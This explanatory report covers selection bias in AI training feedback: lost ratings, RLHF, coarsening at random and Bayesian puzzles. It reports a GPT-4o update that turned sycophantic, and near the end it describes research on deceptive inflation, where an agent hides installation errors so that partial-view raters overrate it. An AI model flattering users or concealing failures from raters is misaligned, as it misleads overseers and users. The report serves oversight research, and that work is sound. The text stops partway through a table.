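# How AI overseers should reason about training feedback filtered by an unknown process

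## What filtered feedback is and why it misleads

Filtered feedback is feedback on an AI model that some process has selected before anyone draws a conclusion from it. People and AI systems rate and compare a model's answers and score the model on tests. Developers use the results to train the model and to decide whether to release it. Most opinions about a model are never used this way. Users close the window without rating the answer, companies discard some of the ratings they have paid for, and developers choose which test scores to publish.

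Whether a rating survives usually depends on what the rating is, so these losses bias the feedback. Random losses would only make estimates less precise. Collecting more data doesn't remove the bias, because the extra ratings come through the same process.

The error can be large. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed language model whose visible ratings put its quality at 34%, against an estimated 83% after a statistical correction. A gap like that can arise without anyone lying or deleting ratings. Suppose users have 10,000 conversations with a model, of which 8,300 go well and 1,700 go badly. If 1% of the satisfied users and 9.5% of the dissatisfied users leave a rating, the developer sees 83 thumbs up and about 160 thumbs down, which is 34% positive.

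The *overseer* is whoever draws conclusions from feedback on a model. The *filter* is the process that determines which ratings, comparisons or results reach the overseer, and a *report* is what arrives. A report is different from the fact it reports. If a user dislikes an answer, that fact produces a report only if the user clicks thumbs-down and the pipeline keeps the click.

### How ratings train and judge a model

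*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard three-step recipe for learning from human feedback. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, people compare the model's answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer needs the reward model because no company could afford to have people score every answer in that last step.

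Most of the raw material is comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and picks one. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the rater's choice to the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(\text{rater picks A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, raters pick each half the time. If A's score is about 1.1 higher, they pick A three times out of four. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices in the data as closely as possible.

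The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the data don't measure how good an answer is in absolute terms. As Lambert points out, the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. The reward model also learns only from the comparisons that reached it. If the raters who dislike flattery drop out, flattery will score well, and the language model will then train repeatedly to raise that score.

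Ratings from ordinary users can enter training too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with several others, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). The updated model endorsed users' doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began withdrawing it three days after release.

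Feedback is also used to judge a finished model, and the same episode shows how that can fail. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the user results were good. OpenAI had used user approval in both the training and the check on it, so a lean towards agreeable answers could get past both.

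The best-known judging of this kind outside the companies happens on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Arena uses the same Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking.

### Where ratings get lost

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug and is annoyed when the fix doesn't work. An overseer will learn of this only if several other things happen.

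Users can only submit feedback if the product gives them a way to do so. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found no feedback mechanism in 8 of them. The rest nearly always invited complaints but asked for praise less often or in less detail. Some products accepted both kinds of feedback on their website but only complaints, or nothing, on mobile. The researchers also watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. Some of those with a serious problem to report ignored the thumbs buttons, which they saw as just a vote, and looked for a "report" link. The sample is small, but it raises the concern that the most serious complaints may go through a channel the overseer doesn't see.

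Programmers then have to click to give feedback, and they rarely do. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. About 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns (0.6%) got a thumbs up or down. The researchers thought developers weren't motivated to interrupt their work. Developers still showed annoyance in their next messages. An automatic sentiment classifier run on those messages marked about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive.

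Typed reactions are filtered too, because a user who wants a better answer has to say what was wrong with the last one, while a satisfied user can just leave. They are also hard to learn from. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on their content helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

The share of positive ratings doesn't show whether satisfied or unhappy users are more likely to rate. Unhappy users were more likely to rate in the deployment with the 34% score, but that may not hold elsewhere. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and 79.8% of the ratings were positive. Satisfied users may have been more likely to rate, but the ratings would also come out about 79% positive if 95% of all conversations had gone well and unhappy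 users were five times as likely to rate.

Developers also pay contractors to rate answers, which avoids the problem of missing clicks but introduces others. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a public NVIDIA dataset for training reward models. Its guidelines told annotators to skip any item containing personally identifiable information, which presumably reduced the number of users' CVs, letters and medical questions in the data. The vendor then removed the work of annotators it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with the others. Finally, the dataset's makers dropped every item whose helpfulness scores from different annotators varied by more than two points on a five-point scale, about 10% of the samples.

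Each of these rules has a sensible reason, but together they remove minority opinions and contested answers, so the surviving ratings look more unanimous than the raters were. *HelpSteer2* acknowledges that annotators may disagree because of taste rather than because someone misread the task. Discarding data is also routine elsewhere, and Lambert tells teams that buy ratings from a vendor to expect to discard a larger share of the early batches.

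The last loss happens at publication. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company in that position can publish only the best score. Luck inflates the best of 27 noisy scores, and would do so even if all 27 variants were the same model.

People disagree about how much this matters on Arena. Arena replied that the gain is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes come in. On the usual Elo scale, 11 points turns an even match into a win rate of about 51.6%. The point about new votes is a good one, because the variant wasn't selected for doing well on them. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of April, still lets companies test several unreleased variants and see the results privately, but it marks a released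 model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

Most published test results have no such correction. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases.

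### Who the overseer may be

The overseer may be a person, such as an engineer reading a dashboard or an evaluator deciding whether a model is fit for release, but increasingly it is another AI model. Many teams now use AI feedback in place of human ratings because it is much cheaper. According to Lambert, the balance between the two in the latest models is not public.

An AI grader is at best a partial way around the filter, even though it can score every conversation, including the ones that users left unrated. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared revised answers that a model wrote with and without access to the user's feedback. When only the feedback had made a fix possible, AI judges often failed to recognise the corrected answer and preferred the worse one, because they lacked information that the user had. A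 developer who lets such a judge decide which ratings to keep adds another stage to the filter.

The overseer can also be the model being rated. Ordinary training nudges the model towards whatever scored well, without anyone asking where the scores came from. But a developer can give a model a log of its own ratings and ask what it should do differently. That model is then in the same position as the engineer. It has 83 thumbs up, 160 thumbs down and no ratings for the other 9,757 conversations, and it will make the same mistake if it assumes the rated conversations represent all of them.

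### What the overseer doesn't know

An overseer with a pile of reports is missing three pieces of information, and it's easy to run them together.

The overseer sees only the ratings that the filter lets through. This is difficult to handle when a rating's chance of being seen depends on the quality the overseer wants to estimate. Statisticians call such ratings "missing not at random".

Another question is whether the reports are true. *Honest reporting* is the assumption that reports may leave things out but contain nothing false. This is a weak guarantee, since a seller who mentions only a product's good points satisfies it. It also covers only what the report is about. A thumbs-up is honest if the user was pleased, even if the conversation served them badly. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a marked potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher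 share of thumbs up than average.

The remaining unknown is the *base distribution*, which is all the conversations that took place, rated or not, in their true proportions. A change in this distribution and a change in the filter can look identical to the overseer. In the Claude ratings, Sharma and colleagues saw signs of vulnerability among users become more common during 2025. People may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or fewer people may have sent in complaints about failed basic tasks as the model got better at them, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of the ratings. The researchers could not tell which explanation was correct.

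### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule for changing one's mind on evidence is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of something are a probability of 3/4. The rule says:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the evidence if the claim is true}}{\text{chance of the evidence if the claim is false}}$$

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, gives a small example. A biased coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three. Both biases are equally likely at the start, so the odds that the coin favors heads are 1 to 1. A head is twice as probable if the coin favors heads, so each head doubles those odds and each tail halves them. Someone who flips the coin three times and sees three heads has odds of 8 to 1 that it favors heads, or a probability of about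 89%.

An overseer's prior odds should describe the base distribution, meaning the feedback before any filtering. If the overseer takes those odds from last year's ratings, they already reflect last year's filter.

Suppose a friend flips the coin ten times, out of sight, and then mentions that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The evidence is now the friend's remark, so the fraction has to compare how likely that remark was under each bias. Doubling the odds three times, as before, is correct under a condition called coarsening at random, but not in general. If the friend had decided in advance to name those three flips whatever they showed, the answer is still 8 to 1. If the friend mentions only heads, the seven unmentioned flips count as evidence too.

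## Update on the report, not on the fact reported

A model writes two answers. Each is good with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and a reliable rater marks both. The overseer doesn't see the marks, only the message "at least one was rated good". What is the chance that both answers are good?

The message is true, but to settle the question the overseer also needs to know which message would have arrived in the other cases. The three filters below could each have produced this message, and none of them ever sends anything false.

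- The *announce-if-true* filter sends "at least one was rated good" whenever that is the case, and "neither was rated good" otherwise.
- The *random-pick* filter chooses one of the two answers by coin toss and passes on its rating without identifying the answer. A good rating becomes "at least one was rated good", and a bad rating becomes "at least one was rated bad".
- The *bad-news-first* filter sends "at least one was rated bad" whenever there is a bad rating to pass on. It sends the good message only if there isn't one.

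Before any message arrives, there are four equally likely cases. For each filter, the table gives the chance that the overseer hears "at least one was rated good".

| Case | Prior | Announce-if-true | Random-pick | Bad-news-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first good | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only the second good | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Neither good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

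To get the chance that both are good, multiply each entry by its prior and divide the "both good" product by the total for the column:

$$\text{announce-if-true: } \frac{1/4}{1/4+1/4+1/4}=\frac13 \qquad \text{random-pick: } \frac{1/4}{1/4+1/8+1/8}=\frac12 \qquad \text{bad-news-first: } \frac{1/4}{1/4}=1$$

An overseer who forgets the filter will rule out the "neither good" case, keep the other three in their old proportions, and get 1/3. This is *naive conditioning*, updating on the reported fact as if being told it were the same as learning it. It is correct for the announce-if-true filter but wrong for the other two.

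Suppose the overseer doesn't know which filter is at work and considers all three equally likely. It's tempting to average the three answers, which gives about 61%. That is a mistake, because the message is also evidence about the filter. The announce-if-true filter sends it in three cases out of four, the random-pick filter half the time, and the bad-news-first filter one time in four. Once the message has arrived, the three filters have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the weighted answer is

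$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac16\cdot 1=\tfrac12.$$

Yudkowsky discusses an older form of this puzzle in *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, on Read the Sequences. A mathematician has two children. If someone asks her whether at least one is a boy and she says yes, the chance that both are boys is 1/3. If she volunteers that at least one is a boy, the chance depends on how likely a mother of one boy and one girl would be to mention the boy. If she would be equally likely to mention either child, the chance is 1/2. If she would always mention the boy, it is 1/3, the same as when she was asked.

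Naive conditioning gives the correct probability again if the random-pick filter's message identifies the answer, as in "the first answer was rated good". Whether both answers are good or only the first is, the filter sends this message half the time, when the coin picks the first answer. Those two cases were equally likely before the message and still are, so the chance that both answers are good is 1/2, which is also what naive conditioning gives. The overseer therefore doesn't need to correct for the random pick if the pipeline logs which item it sampled, unless a summary drops that information.

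### The naive space and the sophisticated space

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, trace the error to the list of possibilities that people condition on. The *naive space* lists only the ways the world might be, such as the four cases in the table. The *sophisticated space* pairs each way the world might be with each report that could arrive in it. The random-pick filter gives six pairs, because each of the two mixed cases can lead to either message. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives the right answer in the sophisticated space because the filter's behaviour is part of the model there.

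One of their examples is the three-prisoners puzzle. Two of the prisoners a, b and c will die, and each is equally likely to be the survivor. Prisoner a persuades the jailer, who knows the outcome, to name one prisoner other than a who will die. The jailer names b. In the naive space, a rules out the case in which b lives and puts his own chance of survival at 1/2, up from 1/3.

The sophisticated space contains four pairs. The story doesn't give the probability $p$ that the jailer names b when a is the survivor.

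| Survivor | Jailer names | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | $p/3$ |
| a | c | $(1-p)/3$ |
| b | c | $1/3$ |
| c | b | $1/3$ |

The jailer names b in only two of these pairs, so

$$P(a \text{ survives} \mid \text{jailer names } b)=\frac{p/3}{p/3+1/3}=\frac{p}{1+p}.$$

If the jailer tosses a coin when there is a choice, $p$ is 1/2 and the answer is 1/3. Prisoner a has learned nothing about his own fate, although c's chance has risen to 2/3. If the jailer avoids naming b whenever possible, $p$ is 0, and a now knows he will die.

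When the jailer says "b", naive conditioning gives the right answer only if $p=1$, meaning he always names b when he can. But if that jailer said "c", b would have to be the survivor, and naive conditioning would still put a's chance of survival at 1/2. So no value of $p$ makes naive conditioning right for both answers.

Naive conditioning raises a's chance to 1/2 whichever name he hears, so he could have raised it without asking, which shows that something has gone wrong. Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, raises this objection with a version of the puzzle that has one execution, where the prisoner seems to worsen his own prospects just by getting the guard to talk. The same check works on feedback. If a vendor's weekly email always contains a success story, and the overseer's opinion of the model rises each week, the overseer is updating on the stories rather than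 on the fact that the vendor sent them.

The Monty Hall puzzle has the same structure. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat. The contestant's door corresponds to prisoner a. If the host chooses at random when both of the other doors hide goats, the contestant's door keeps its 1/3 chance and the remaining door has 2/3, so switching is better. If he chooses some other way, switching wins with probability $1/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the probability that he opens the door he did when both of the other doors hide goats. Since $p$ is at most 1, switching always has at least an even chance of winning.

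An AI evaluator can easily end up in the contestant's position. Suppose exactly one of three candidate models meets a safety standard, and a team that favours model 1 asks an auditor to name a rival that fails. The auditor names model 3. If the auditor tosses a coin to decide which rival to name whenever both fail, model 1 still has a 1/3 chance of meeting the standard and model 2 has a 2/3 chance, though the team may feel that the two are now equally likely.

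People in several fields have drawn the same distinction. Jaeger (2011), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, separates "U is observed" from "U has occurred". In philosophy, Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not Maximize Expected Accuracy*, argues that to have the most accurate beliefs on average, someone who learns P should update on the proposition that they learned P, rather than on P itself.

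### When an overseer can ignore the filter

The sophisticated space takes more work to use. The overseer has to think of reports that never arrived and assign them probabilities, and the list of possible reports can grow too long to compute with. So it would be useful to know when the naive space gives the same answer.

Statisticians came to this question through incomplete data. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that made some values go missing, and called the main one "missing at random". Dawid and Dickey's *Likelihood and Bayesian Inference from Selectively Reported Data* (1977) dealt with results that someone has chosen to report. In 1985 Glenn Shafer argued that updating on a fact is legitimate only under a *protocol*, a rule fixed beforehand that lists the fact among the things one might learn. Heitjan and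 Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, widened Rubin's condition from missing values to *coarse* data, where the analyst sees only a set that contains the true value, such as a rounded number or the report "at least one was rated good".

Heitjan and Rubin's condition is *coarsening at random*, or CAR. A filter satisfies it if each report is equally likely in every case that the report is consistent with. Grünwald and Halpern state it in four equivalent forms, in a theorem they credit to Gill, van der Laan and Robins. Let $U$ be the set of cases in which a report is true, and let "told $U$" mean that the overseer receives that report. Reports are honest, and cases with zero probability don't count. Then the following are equivalent:

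- (a) $P(w \mid \text{told } U)=P(w \mid U)$ for every case $w$ in $U$. In other words, naive conditioning gives the right answer.
- (b) Given that $U$ is true, whether $w$ is the actual case is independent of whether the overseer is told $U$.
- (c) $P(\text{told } U \mid w)=P(\text{told } U \mid U)$ for every $w$ in $U$.
- (d) $P(\text{told } U \mid w)=P(\text{told } U \mid w')$ for every pair of cases $w$ and $w'$ in $U$.

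The link between (a) and (d) takes two lines. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(w\mid \text{told } U)=\frac{P(\text{told } U\mid w)\,P(w)}{P(\text{told } U)}.$$

If the chance of being told $U$ is the same number $c$ in every case in $U$, then $P(\text{told } U)=c\,P(U)$. The $c$ cancels in Bayes' rule, leaving the naive answer, $P(w)/P(U)$. Conversely, if the naive answer is right for every $w$ in $U$, then $P(\text{told } U\mid w)=P(\text{told } U)/P(U)$, which doesn't depend on $w$.

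Form (d) is the one to use as a test because it involves only the filter and needs no prior. The random-pick filter fails it because the chance of the good message is 1 when both answers are good and 1/2 when only one is. The size of $c$ makes no difference, so a channel that loses 99% of its reports still passes if it loses the same share in every case.

The theorem applies to one report at a time. If the jailer always names b when he can, the answer "b" passes the test and the answer "c" fails it. An overseer who already has a report needs only that report to pass. But an overseer who wants to build naive conditioning into an automatic grader needs every possible report to pass, which is what people usually mean by saying that a filter satisfies CAR.

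Rubin's second condition is that the parameters governing the filter must be distinct from the quantity being estimated. This is easy to overlook when estimating a general quantity such as a model's overall quality. Suppose users rate 10% of their conversations with good models and 1% of those with poor models, but within each model they are as likely to rate a bad conversation as a good one. The visible ratings then fairly represent each model's conversations. But the *number* of ratings is also evidence about quality, and an analyst who ignores the filter loses that evidence.

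### Why overlapping reports cause trouble

If reports are honest and no two possible reports can be true in the same case, naive conditioning is always right. The filter can send only one report in each case, so a report has probability 1 of being sent in every case consistent with it, as form (d) requires. The announce-if-true filter works this way, and so does any channel that truthfully answers a fixed yes-or-no question.

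Data can go missing for a definite reason and still meet this condition. In Jaeger's example, a clinic gives every patient one test and gives a second test only to those who come out positive on the first. The possible records are "negative, no second test", "positive, negative" and "positive, positive". These don't overlap, so the missing results cause no problem. The same is true of a rating pipeline that sends an answer to a second reviewer only when the first one flags it, because the decision to skip the second review depends only on the first reviewer's verdict, which the overseer can see. The condition would not be met if the pipeline collected both verdicts and then deleted the second one whenever it was unfavourable.

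When reports overlap, more than one can be true, and how the filter chooses between them carries information. *Robust Probability Updating* (Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a fair die. Someone rolls it out of sight and can say only "the result is 1, 2, 3 or 4" or "the result is 3, 4, 5 or 6". The listener hears the first statement and has to work out the chance that the result is a 3.

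Naive conditioning gives 1/4. Now suppose the speaker tosses a coin whenever both statements are true, and consider 6,000 rolls. About 1,000 of them are 1s and 1,000 are 2s, and all of these lead to the first statement. Of the 1,000 or so 3s, only 500 do, and the same goes for the 4s. The speaker makes the first statement about 3,000 times in total, and the result is a 3 in 500 of them, or 1/6. If the speaker makes the first statement with probability $\alpha$ after a 3 or a 4, the general answer is

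$$P(3\mid \text{first statement})=\frac{\alpha}{2+2\alpha}.$$

This equals 1/4 only when $\alpha=1$, and in that case naive conditioning is wrong about the second statement. (For a listener who doesn't know $\alpha$, van Ommen and colleagues recommend a cautious answer, which here also comes to 1/6.)

In feedback, the die roll could be a quality grade from 1 to 6, with all grades equally likely. Suppose a summary reads "grade 3 or higher". Naive conditioning gives a 1/2 chance that the grade is a 5 or a 6. If a coin toss picks the summary whenever "grade 4 or lower" is also true, the chance is 2/3, because a 3 or a 4 would have produced "grade 4 or lower" half the time.

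Grünwald and Halpern prove that this is typical. If there are two possible reports and the filter sometimes sends each, CAR fails unless the chance that both are true is 0 or 1. Suppose only the first report is true. The filter must then send it with probability 1. CAR requires the same probability wherever the first report is true, including when both are, so the filter never sends the second report when both are true. By CAR, it then never sends the second report at all, which contradicts the assumption that it sometimes does.

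The argument extends to any number of reports and gives a test that an overseer can do on paper. Under CAR, a report has the same probability in every case where it is true. If silence counts as a report, exactly one report is made in each case, so the probabilities of the reports that are true in that case must add up to 1. If no set of probabilities does this for every case, no filter on that channel satisfies CAR.

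| Channel | What CAR requires | Can CAR hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful answer to a fixed question | yes = 1; no = 1 | Always |
| The die with two statements | first = 1; second = 1; first + second = 1 | Never |
| Complaints only | silence = 1; silence + complaint = 1 | Only if nobody complains |
| Thumbs up or down | up + silence = 1; down + silence = 1 | Only if up = down |
| Auditor names any one of two failing models | each pair of names adds up to 1 | Only if every chance is exactly 1/2 |

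Complaints-only channels are common, and some of the mobile apps that Frik and colleagues inspected use them. Satisfied users can't send anything, so silence is certain after a good answer but not after a bad one. Suppose 30% of answers are bad and half of the users who get one complain. Among the silent conversations, the share with a bad answer is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. An overseer who ignores silence because it can follow either a good or a bad answer will keep its estimate at 30%, which is too high.

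A channel that shows both thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can satisfy CAR, but only if satisfied and dissatisfied users have the same *response rate*, the probability that a conversation of a given kind yields a visible rating. In the worked example at the start of this report, the rates were 1% and 9.5%.

Naive conditioning works for the auditor in the last row, who is free to name any failing model, including the team's favourite. This auditor names model 3 half the time whether model 1 or model 2 is the safe one, so hearing "model 3 fails" leaves models 1 and 2 equally likely to be safe. The earlier auditor could name only a rival and so could never report that model 1 failed, which made the answer misleading. Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, use an abstract form of this example and note that a biased coin can destroy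 the CAR property.

People disagree about how much this fragility matters. Jaeger argues that the most reasonable assumption is a stronger condition, *coarsening completely at random*, because only that condition still holds after small changes in how the filter makes its random choices. Gill and Grünwald think this is too strict, because a fair coin is a natural object that doesn't need fine-tuning. But they show that some CAR filters need extremely complicated machinery, and they agree with Jaeger that filters satisfying CAR but not the stronger condition will be very rare in practice.

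Grünwald and Halpern describe a simple way to meet the stronger condition. The reporter first picks a question, without regard to the truth, and then reports the true answer to it. The possible answers to each question must cover every case without overlapping. A friend who decides in advance to reveal the fourth, sixth and ninth coin flips follows this procedure, as does a developer who draws 500 conversation numbers at random and obtains a rating for each one. A developer who reads the conversations before deciding which ones are worth rating does not follow it.

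### What the test leaves open

The reports alone can't show whether a filter satisfies CAR. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved that, for any finite set of possible reports, every pattern of frequencies is compatible with some filter that satisfies CAR. The developer with 10,000 conversations received 83 thumbs up and 160 thumbs down. We would expect those counts if 8,300 conversations went well and unhappy users were 9.5 times as likely to respond. We would also expect them if about 3,400 conversations went well and everyone responded at the same rate of 2.4%. Only the second explanation satisfies CAR, and more ratings from the same channel would never show which explanation is correct.

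Medical researchers have the same problem when patients drop out of a trial. Grünwald and Halpern describe a drug study in which researchers measure blood pressure before and after treatment but have no final reading for the dropouts. If the drug worked equally well on dropouts and everyone else, the researchers can ignore the missing readings. They can't check this with the data they have, and Grünwald and Halpern mention an actual study in which physicians judged the two groups to be very different.

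Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved that data can't confirm CAR, and summed this up as "CAR is everything". Grünwald and Halpern added that "sometimes CAR is nothing", because a list of the possible reports can sometimes rule it out. The lists in the table above rule it out for the die and the complaints-only channel before any report comes in.

Shafer's more basic objection is that people often have no protocol to reason about. In *On the History and Limitations of Probability Updating*, Shafer (2021) considers the usual Bayesian reply, that one should condition on everything one has learned, including the fact that one learned it. He answers that this requires a probability model of the entire learning process, which often nobody can supply. The prisoner may have no idea how the jailer chooses. In the earlier *Response*, Shafer concludes that such a prisoner can't make a good Bayesian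 argument, and warns that people who condition on whatever they hear may be open to manipulation by those who supply the information.

He allows that an argument without a protocol can still persuade if nothing has systematically biased the choice of information. But he admits that he can't make "no systematic bias" precise without describing a random mechanism for the choice, and such a description would be a protocol.

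The objection has less force for training feedback than for everyday life, because much of the protocol is on record. A product's code fixes which buttons users see, and a vendor's guidelines tell annotators what to skip, so an overseer can usually list the possible reports. The code doesn't contain the probabilities, such as how often an annoyed user clicks, but these are only a few numbers, and the overseer can try several values and see how much the conclusion changes. For cases where the overseer can't even list the possible reports, Grünwald and Halpern mention the crude fallback of ignoring the report, which they say does better than naive conditioning in many situations. Ignoring the report would give the prisoner the right answer if the jailer tosses a coin, since his chance of being spared then stays at 1/3.

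### A checklist for a feedback channel

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether 90% or 30% of users are happy with a new version of a model, and considers the two equally likely. The support team forwards one comment from a happy user.

1. List the cases that matter for the decision. Here there are two, "90% happy" and "30% happy".
2. List everything the channel could have delivered, including silence. The team could have forwarded a happy comment, an unhappy comment or nothing.
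3. Estimate the chance of the actual report in each case. If the team forwards a comment drawn at random, and happy and unhappy users are equally likely to write in, the chances are 0.9 and 0.3. If the team looks for a happy comment and has fifty to search through, it will almost certainly find one in either case, and both chances are close to 1.
4. Compare the chances across the cases that the report is consistent with. If they are equal, the overseer can ignore the filter and only needs to cross out the cases that the report contradicts. A hand-picked happy comment contradicts neither case, so the odds stay even. If the chances differ, multiply the odds by their ratio. A randomly drawn happy comment makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of the better version, or 75%.
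5. If the filter is unknown, repeat the third and fourth steps for each plausible filter and check whether the decision changes. An overseer who needs 70% confidence to approve the release would approve it if the team drew the comment at random, and hold it back if the team picked it out, so it's worth asking the team how it chose.

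## Check whether the reports are honest

In every example so far, the reports were true even when the filter was selective, so the overseer could rule cases out. After the message "at least one was rated good", the probability that neither answer was good was zero under all three filters.

Now suppose the announce-if-true filter sometimes sends a false message. It still sends "at least one was rated good" whenever that is true, but it also sends it with probability $\varepsilon$ when neither answer was good. The chance that both are good becomes

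$$P(\text{both good}\mid\text{message})=\frac{0.25}{0.75+0.25\,\varepsilon}.$$

This is 1/3 if $\varepsilon$ is 0, as before. It falls to about 32% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and to 1/4 if $\varepsilon$ is 1. In the last case the filter sends the same message whatever the ratings were, so the overseer keeps its prior of 1/4.

The fall is small because only one case in four can lead to a false message. False reports do more harm when bad answers are common. If each answer has a 1/10 chance of being good, both are bad 81% of the time. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the filter sends a false message in 8.1% of all cases and a true one in 19%. About 30% of the messages are therefore false, but an overseer who assumes honest reporting will put that figure at zero.

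How much a second report helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose a second reporter makes the same kind of error at the same rate and also sends the good message. If its errors are independent, the chance that neither answer is good drops from 30% to about 4%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 30%. So the overseer needs to know why reports are false as well as how often.

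### Why a rating may be false

Some raters lie. Someone might vote for their employer's model on a public leaderboard, for example. Liars choose the direction of the error and can coordinate, so collecting more reports may not help. (People who want a particular conclusion can also reach it without lying, by leaving out true reports.)

Other raters are careless. Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B 75% of the time, but 20% of all choices are coin flips. A then wins 70% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap of 0.85 instead of 1.10. A is still ahead, and an overseer who knows about the 20% can recover the correct gap. Carelessness is worse when the overseer is looking for something rare. If 1% of answers are harmful and 5% of ratings are coin flips, raters will flag about 3.5% of answers, and more than 70% of the flags will be on harmless ones.

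A rating can also be sincere and careful but measure something other than what the rater was asked about. This failure is the hardest to catch because nobody has done anything wrong. For example, a rater who is asked whether some code works may only be able to tell whether it looks right. Other raters with the same information will tend to make the same mistake, so a hundred ratings may be little more reliable than one.

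### Raters who see only part of the work

AI agents do much of their work, such as reading web pages and running commands, without the user seeing it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what standard training does when raters see only part of what the AI did.

In their model, a rater looks at the visible part of a run, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. Each run has a real value, $G$, but the rater compares runs by their expected value under that belief, $G_{\text{obs}}$. The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with $G_{\text{obs}}$ as the score. Standard training treats the rater as having seen everything, so it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ and uses it as if it were $G$.

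A *policy* specifies how the AI behaves in every situation. Let $J$ be the average real value of the runs that a policy produces, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average value they appear to have. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, standard training favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. The proof assumes that what happened in a run fully determines what the rater sees.

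The rater will overrate some runs and underrate others. Let $\bar E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overrates a policy's runs, counting zero for runs the rater doesn't overrate, and let $\bar E^-$ be the same for underrating. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+\bar E^+-\bar E^-.$$

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that $\bar E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than under the reference policy. The AI looks better, and the rater overrates it more.
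- *Overjustification* means that $\bar E^-$ and $J$ are both lower. The rater underrates the AI less, but the AI does less good. Their example is a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything.

Their main theorem compares a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$ with one that is best by $J$ but not by $J_{\text{obs}}$. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The first policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so by the equation above, its $\bar E^+-\bar E^-$ must be higher. That means $\bar E^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or $\bar E^-$ is lower, which is overjustification.

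In one example, an AI that installs software has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The AI can also run the installation with a command that discards error messages, in which case failure subtracts 6. The rater sees only the log, which looks the same after a hidden failure as it would if the AI had stopped after the driver.

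The table gives the average value of each option in two situations. In the first, the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there's a 50% chance that the AI hid a failure. In the second, the installation works 10% of the time, and the rater thinks that chance is 90%.

| After installing the driver | First: real value | First: looks worth | Second: real value | Second: looks worth |
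|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

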